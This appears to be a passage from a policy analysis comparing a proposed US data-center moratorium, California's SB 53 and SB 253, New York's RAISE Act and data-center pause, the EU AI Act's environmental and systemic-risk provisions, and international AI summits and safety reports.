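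The final section would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those the eight conditions describe. The ban covers chips, computers, networking equipment and storage, including resale between foreign countries and transfers within a country. The sponsors probably want to stop companies from building abroad during the halt. The ban would make that much harder, because American export rules already reach many chips made abroad with American technology.

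Here the vague conditions would have immediate legal force. The Secretary of Commerce would have to judge whether Japan's or Germany's laws prevented job displacement and environmental harm well enough, with no American laws for comparison. No country appears to meet every condition, so the ban would presumably apply to every country, including allies, from the first day.

The export ban would also remain in force after Congress ended the halt, unless Congress repealed it too. Suppose Congress eventually settled for testing frontier models and a modest clean-power rule. American companies could build again, but other countries would still have to meet all the original conditions, including those on union jobs and shared wealth, before they could buy chips for the same purpose. If the sponsors wanted to encourage foreign governments to regulate AI, they could have allowed exports to any country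 that met the AI safety condition.

### Two California laws from one senator

California's Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, wrote a separate law for each danger, SB 253 (2023) on companies' greenhouse gas emissions and SB 53 (2025) on frontier AI.

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the incident involves one of a few specified dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Air pollution from a data center would not count, however many people it harmed. Developers must report critical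 safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 253 applies to companies in any industry, including AI, that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. From 2026 they must report emissions from their own operations and from the power they buy, and from 2027 they must also report the emissions of their suppliers and customers. The California Air Resources Board enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $500,000 a year. An AI developer that rents chips from a cloud company will generally report the emissions from those chips under the 2027 requirement.

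Google falls under both laws but reports to a different office for each, so neither office has to judge a subject outside its expertise. Both laws apply above a numerical threshold that a company's accountants or engineers can check in advance. However, the laws restrict little. A company can comply with SB 253 while its emissions double, and a developer under SB 53 can release a model without the state's approval. The moratorium bill is far more ambitious on both subjects but, unlike the California laws, has not been enacted.

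The main benefit of separate bills is that a governor can sign one and reject another. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety bill, in September 2025 and the next month vetoed AB 93, which would have required data centers to report their water use. If the legislature had combined the two, Newsom would have had to accept or reject both, and he might well have vetoed the AI safety rules because of the water reporting requirement. Keeping the bills separate hurt supporters of water reporting, because their proposal was not part of a popular AI bill.

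Wiener's choice of separate laws is weaker evidence about strategy than it appears, because the laws passed two years apart and California's constitution limits each statute to one subject. Courts interpret that rule generously, but a bill covering both corporate emissions and loss of control over AI would invite a lawsuit. Congress has no such rule, so Sanders could combine subjects that a California legislator would have to keep apart.

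### New York's safety law and its moratorium

New York has also kept the two subjects apart. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The final version, which the legislature completed in 2026, uses SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

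Leaving climate out of the law did not protect its strongest parts from opponents of AI regulation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, and would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version had neither those penalties nor the prohibition. Federal opposition also threatens the law. The month after Hochul signed it, Highland County Press reported that the Trump administration was vowing to scuttle state AI rules it considered crippling to the industry.

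Hochul then halted large data centers by a different route. On July 14, 2026, she issued Executive Order 62, which directed the state's environmental department to pause its review of incomplete permit applications for sites that use or could use at least 50 megawatts. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* explains that the Department of Public Service will meanwhile study the environmental effects of data centers across the state. According to the law firm Linklaters, the pause lasts one year, and data centers requesting almost 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May.

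The order is an ordinary planning measure with a fixed end. Applications that were already complete can go ahead, whereas the federal bill would stop even construction that had begun. A member of Hochul's staff told Axios that the order would affect a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County if the project still needed certain environmental permits. After the pause, the state plans to give local governments a framework for negotiating with developers. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework will include guidance on asking for infrastructure investments and union labor. The federal bill would make union jobs a condition for building anything.

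Each of New York's two measures covers some cases that the other misses. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, a new 45-megawatt site, just under the order's limit, could perform 10^26 operations in about three months. The order would not cover it, but the RAISE Act would apply to a large developer that trained a frontier model there, or that trained one in Texas and offered it to New Yorkers. A 200-megawatt site that only stores photographs would need the state's environmental approval, but it would not involve the AI office, and no one would have to judge whether it posed a catastrophic risk.

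But because the measures are separate, the pause gives AI safety advocates no bargaining power. It will end in July 2027 whether or not New York has learned to oversee frontier models, and no AI company has to accept a stronger RAISE Act to get its permits back.

New York's legislature had passed a stronger measure on data centers, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4, 2026. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* describes a one-year halt to new permits for sites with a peak load above 20 megawatts. The bill would also require data centers to eventually rely mostly on renewable energy and to fund projects that benefit nearby communities. In WAMC's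 *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026), Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called it "more of an omnibus bill", combining several earlier ones, and a compromise with advocates who had sought a three-year ban.

Bundling is common in data center law, and this bundle passed easily. Its parts all concern the same buildings, and the same officials can enforce most of them. It also has a fixed time limit, so disagreement over one part can't prolong the halt. But the bill has moved slowly since it passed. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that Governor Hochul had until December to approve it. On December 2, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill was still on its way to her desk and that environmental advocates were urging her to sign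 it.

Other states' measures also tend to have one main subject. McGuireWoods (2026), another law firm, describes an order by Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, that suspends new grid connections for data centers until the grid operator and the utility regulator finish an audit. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, ordered that developers pay for their own energy infrastructure and get local approval before the state issues permits. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April over a problem with an exemption. A narrow bill can fail over a detail, but legislators can usually fix one exemption more easily than they can settle eight national policies.

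### A large bill with no AI safety in it

Even narrow data center bills have struggled in Congress. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, passed the House 417 to 3 in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). Less than two weeks later, Democrats blocked it in the Senate. Sivak and Merino (2026), in *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*, present this as a refusal to give Republicans a success just before the elections.

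A nationwide moratorium had little support in Congress before the elections. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would vote on data center energy bills but not on a halt. Later that month, the committee's top Democrat, Frank Pallone, threatened a national moratorium if his party won the House and the industry did not accept guardrails (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Democrats have since won the House. Like the moratorium bill, Pallone's threat uses a halt as leverage, but a committee chair can choose which guardrails to ask for and change them during negotiations, whereas the bill would fix them at the start.

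Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat on the same committee, is planning a "mega" data center bill. His existing bills suggest what it might contain. The mildest would require the federal energy regulator to hold a conference and recommend ways to protect households from data centers' electricity costs. It cleared the committee (Office of Rep. Greg Landsman's *Landsman Passes Five Affordability and Transparency Efforts out of Committee*). Another, from July 2026, would have the EPA commission the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study data centers' environmental effects (Office of Rep. Greg Landsman's *Landsman Introduced Third AI Data Center Bill in Congress* (2026)).

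Rep. Greg Landsman's strongest proposal already combines a few aims. The No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centers pay the full cost of their power and infrastructure, require study of their environmental effects, and ban nondisclosure agreements with elected officials, according to his office's *Landsman Leads New Bill Requiring Big Tech to Pay for Data Centers*. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *No Harm Data Centers Act*, lists a 50-megawatt threshold for the bill's electricity rules and penalties of up to $10 million a day.

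None of these bills concerns what AI models can do. A package built from them would cover electricity costs, environmental research and open government, all of which matter to people living near a proposed site. A power threshold suits all three purposes fairly well, since a large load strains the grid and brings the developer to the town. The package would be easier to enforce than the moratorium bill, and a Republican who wants lower household electricity bills could support most of it.

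A rule that data centers must pay their own way would have mixed results for AI safety advocates. It would raise the cost of compute slightly, but it could remove the complaint that brings many people to protests. AI safety would then depend on its own bills and votes, as it does in California and New York.

The measures below differ most in how they end. California's laws impose continuing duties and halt nothing, New York's pause ends on a set date, and the federal halt would end only when a future Congress agrees on almost everything the halt's sponsors want.

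| Measure | Trigger | Agency | Test | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium bill, S. 4214 (not passed) | A site that develops or runs AI models at scale, or can draw over 20 megawatts and has dense racks or liquid cooling | Energy Department for reports and checks on the halt; Commerce Department for exports | Eight conditions on AI products, jobs, wealth, utility bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and labor | Laws that meet every condition and expressly end the halt; none for the export ban |
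| California SB 53 (in force) | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Whether the developer publishes and follows a safety plan and reports incidents on time | No halt to end; duties last while the developer is above the thresholds |
| California SB 253 (in force) | Annual revenue above $1 billion and business in California | Air Resources Board | Whether the company reports its emissions properly | No halt to end; duties last while the company is above the threshold |
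| New York Executive Order 62 (in force) | A site that uses or could use at least 50 megawatts and has an incomplete permit application | Department of Environmental Conservation; Department of Public Service | A statewide study of environmental effects | The pause ends after one year |

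## Environmental harm inside European rules and international reports on AI risk

A legislature can also join the two aims by widening its definition of AI risk to include environmental damage. A company would then assess pollution in the same process as loss of control, and the law would not need a separate condition on emissions like the one in the American moratorium bill. The European Union has partly done this. Its AI Act includes environmental protection among its purposes, but the Act's strictest duties barely address it.

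### Where the environment appears in the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. One of its aims, under Article 1, is a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The Charter requires EU institutions to build environmental protection into their policies, but it doesn't give individuals a right to sue over pollution. Article 1 therefore helps judges interpret the rest of the Act more than it restricts companies.

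Environmental harm is also part of the definition of a serious incident, which developers of the most capable models have to report. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious injury, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, interpreted "indirectly" broadly, so that a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If an AI system misread a sensor at a chemical plant and the plant then released toxic waste into a river, the accident would qualify. Exhaust from the gas turbines that power a data center normally would not, because nothing has malfunctioned.

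The Act addresses energy use mainly through documentation requirements. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They don't have to publish the figure, but must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The Act sets no limit on energy use and does not require figures on water or emissions. It also requires the Commission to request technical standards for energy-efficient models, and it encourages voluntary codes of conduct on reducing AI's environmental impact. By August 2028 the Commission must report on the standards and say whether binding measures are needed.

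### What Parliament asked for and what survived

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 treated environmental sustainability as little more than a suggested topic for voluntary codes. In the European Parliament, the Greens, whose negotiators included Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, pressed hard for environmental duties. In June 2023 Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a negotiating position that contained several. Parliament's position would have required high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record their energy use. It would also have required developers of foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, to reduce foreseeable risks to the environment as well as to health, safety, rights and democracy.

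Negotiations with national governments, which ended in December 2023, removed both duties. The final law kept the energy documentation and the standards, but replaced the broad duty to reduce risks with a narrower one that covers only "systemic" risks from the most capable models.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It left the environmental provisions almost unchanged. The Act's purposes, its definitions of serious incidents and systemic risk, and the energy documentation are the same, and the only change to the article on voluntary codes concerns smaller companies. The summary of the Act's aims in the introduction to the amendments omits the environment, but it doesn't alter Article 1. The provisions may have survived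 because they cost companies so little that nobody opposed them.

### Two lists of risks in the Code of Practice

The Act counts a risk as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on those models. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That list does not include the environment, and neither do the examples in the Act's Recital 110, which range from major accidents to discriminatory content. The examples are not exhaustive, however, and environmental damage could qualify, for instance as a threat to public health, if it met all three conditions.

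Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. The Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, requires developers to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also gives a longer list of examples that developers must draw on when they consider what else could go wrong. The environment is on this list, along with privacy, mental health, animal welfare, economic security and many others.

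| Step | The four risks on the short list | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Always treated as systemic | The developer considers it, then decides whether it passes the Act's three tests |
| Analyze | Write scenarios, test the model, estimate probability and severity, and monitor the model after release | The same if the developer has identified it as systemic; otherwise nothing further |
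| Set limits | Define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached | The same, or other criteria if capability levels don't suit the risk |
| Decide | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error | The same if the developer has identified it as systemic |

If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. A developer that decides its model poses no systemic risk to the environment doesn't have to take these steps for environmental harm. It must still send the AI Office a report describing how it identified risks, so officials could question the decision. In either case, the developer must report serious environmental harm involving its model within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for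 a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Code's suggested safeguards reflect a concern with misuse. They include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first. These might stop someone from using a model to plan the poisoning of a reservoir, but they would do little about the model's electricity use. A developer that treated emissions as a systemic risk would have to invent its own safeguards, such as a limit on energy per query, or withhold the model.

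Companies have shown little sign of doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's rule on identifying risks with the safety policies of five AI companies, and lists no policy for three others, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The 2025 policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape control, and none of them sets a threshold for environmental damage.

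### Does climate damage pass the legal test?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that AI's contribution to climate change already meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. They also complain that the Code sidelines the environment by mentioning it only on the long list, which leaves unclear whether companies or the AI Office will ever consider it.

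For Hacker and colleagues, the hardest requirement to meet is that the risk be specific to the most advanced models, since older models use electricity too. Almost no risk would qualify if "specific" meant that a whole category of risk must exist only in the newest models, because older models can also help with cyberattacks. Another reading covers any capability that advanced models have, but that includes ordinary text generation, so almost every risk would qualify. They settled on a middle reading, in which a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. This fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, the environmental risk is specific to advanced models, because larger models generally need more energy and water, and "reasoning" models need more still because they do much more computation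 before answering.

For the market test, the paper cites work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on how climate change damages the economy. It also favors interpreting the EU market to include the rights and laws that govern it, so that environmental harm wouldn't have to be translated into money. The paper doesn't separately show that climate damage meets the third test, spreading through products built on the model. A supporter could fill that gap by pointing out that every such product uses electricity whenever it runs the model.

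The argument is clever, but emissions come from building and running a capable model, not from what the model can do. Two models with identical abilities can differ greatly in energy use, and better software keeps reducing the energy needed for a given task. Biological weapons risk doesn't fall with energy use, since an efficient model that can help make a pathogen is at least as dangerous as a wasteful one.

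The other weakness is size, because the Act asks about the risk from each model. Under the assumptions used earlier for American data centers, a 20-megawatt site needs about 200 days to perform 10^26 operations, ten times the amount above which the EU presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities. The emissions would be roughly

20 MW × 4,800 hours = 96,000 MWh, or 0.096 TWh

0.096 TWh × 0.31 million tons per TWh ≈ 30,000 tons of carbon dioxide.

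The EU emits a little over 3 billion tons of greenhouse gases a year, so this training run would add about 0.001 percent. A run a hundred times larger would add 0.1 percent, and serving a popular model to millions of people could add more. Any of these alone would be hard to call a significant impact on the EU market.

Hacker and colleagues could answer that climate change is always the sum of many small contributions, and they treat collective harm as a mark of systemic risk. But the Act's duties apply to one developer's models at a time, so they are poorly suited to a problem that depends on the total. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge some of this difficulty by proposing that future versions of the law drop the market test and stop limiting systemic risk to the most advanced models. The 2026 amendments made neither change.

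### Environmental review before release

In a December 2025 publication from the German Informatics Society, Schön and colleagues call for a standardized assessment of a model's whole life cycle, from mining the raw materials for chips to disposing of old servers, and of its wider effects on society and nature. Developers would have to complete it before releasing a model. Officials would then apply a proportionality test, weighing the model's social benefits against its environmental harms and how fairly those harms are distributed. Outside auditors would verify the figures, and companies would have to publish them.

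This would avoid the argument over the word "specific", because the review would be a separate requirement. Publishing audited figures is the easiest part to defend, since at present a developer need not disclose even its energy figure to anyone but the AI Office. The proportionality test, like the "safe and effective" standard in the American moratorium bill, is much harder to apply, because people use a general-purpose model in too many ways for anyone to add up its benefits before release. The harms that most worry Schön and colleagues are also hard to foresee, because they depend on what customers, such as oil companies, later do with the model.

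It is more practical to measure AI's direct environmental effects by data center than by model. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. So although the EU's AI law mentions the environment, the EU, like California, relies mostly on a separate law to measure the environmental burden.

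### Would a wider list waste scarce evaluators?

People who fear catastrophic AI risk can object that every addition to the list of systemic risks takes effort away from the dangers that could kill the most people. For each systemic risk, a developer must test the model with the best available methods, look for unexpected behavior, and arrange access for outside evaluators. It must send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed. Few people can do this work well, and companies and governments want to hire them.

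In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led the Code's drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk duties. They warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and they asked the European Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier AI. They did not mention the environment, but emissions would be an obvious risk to exclude under their proposal. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The 2026 amendments promise the office "adequate resources" without giving a number.

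Supporters of a wider list can reply that environmental work requires different people, so an engineer who reads electricity meters isn't taking time from a biologist who tests whether a model can help make a virus. Developers already have to document energy use, so a basic assessment would take little extra work. Hacker and colleagues add that governments can save effort by choosing which companies to regulate, for example by size or computing power, without pretending that other models pose no systemic risk.

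The reply is convincing for energy and water, which companies can measure at little cost, but less so for the indirect effects that Schön and colleagues describe, which would need open-ended research into how whole industries use AI. Even if separate specialists do the work, the same executives decide whether to release the model and the same officials read the report. If a report has 40 pages on emissions and 10 on loss of control, busy readers may miss the most important passage.

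The Code's two lists are a sensible compromise between these positions. Moving environmental harm to the short list would be a mistake, because the Code requires developers to set capability levels for every risk there, and no capability level measures pollution. Removing it from the long list would save developers almost no work and might lead them to overlook an unusual danger, such as a model that helps someone release a destructive organism into the wild.

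### The Paris summit

Governments faced the same choice about what to include in their international meetings on AI. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. The 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, issued a declaration with the EU warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies in time for the next meeting.

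France hosted that meeting in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and named it the AI Action Summit. Safety became one topic alongside jobs, investment, access to AI and the environment. About 60 governments and international bodies signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI for people and the planet. They welcomed a new observatory at the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use. France, the UN Environment Programme and the UN's telecommunications agency also launched a coalition for sustainable AI, which many technology companies joined.

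The statement had no warning like the one at Bletchley Park. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to address the risks of rapidly improving AI more urgently. Britain refused to sign, partly because it thought the statement addressed national security too little. The United States also refused, for nearly the opposite reason. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

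The summit is weak evidence that adding the environment to an agenda pushes out safety, though it is sometimes cited as proof. The Trump administration had come to oppose AI regulation and would hardly have accepted a strong safety declaration even if France had left climate off the agenda. France also had a reason to play down the dangers, since President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. Commercial ambition seems a more likely cause of the shift away from safety than environmental concern.

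The summit also did little for the environment. Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity to data center developers with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a reply to Trump's "drill, baby, drill". Nuclear power would keep the new sites' emissions low, but the slogan was meant to attract more of them. Companies could join the coalition for sustainable AI without accepting any limit on their energy use. The Paris summit would have disappointed both campaigners who wanted fewer data centers and those who wanted slower AI development.

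### Two International AI Safety Reports

After the Bletchley Park summit, governments commissioned a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts, came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. It divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with a separate section on the environment under systemic risks.

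The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, used "systemic" for risks that arise from the wide use of AI across society, such as job losses and dependence on a few companies. Environmental harm fits that description easily, because it grows with the amount of computing, whoever does it. The EU's AI Act uses the word for risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

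The 2025 report described general-purpose AI as a moderate but rapidly growing source of environmental harm. It estimated that data centers and data transmission caused about 1 percent of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and that AI used 10 to 28 percent of data centers' energy capacity. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough upper estimate of 0.3 percent for AI's share of these emissions. The report did not present this harm as a catastrophe on the scale of an engineered pandemic.

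The second report, published in February 2026, has a narrower scope. Bengio and more than 100 experts concentrated on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The chapters on systemic risks cover only labor markets and human autonomy, and the environment no longer has its own section. The report still discusses electricity, but mainly as a possible limit on how quickly companies can train larger models.

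The change brings the report closer to the Code's short list and helps readers who want to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous. It doesn't mean that the experts found the environmental harm to be smaller than they had thought. The change probably saved little effort, since the 2025 section was a few pages in a report of about 300 and drew on research that energy specialists had already done. Adding a subject to a scientific review takes one more chapter, but adding it to a law can require every developer to test, report and defend its decisions on that subject for each new model.
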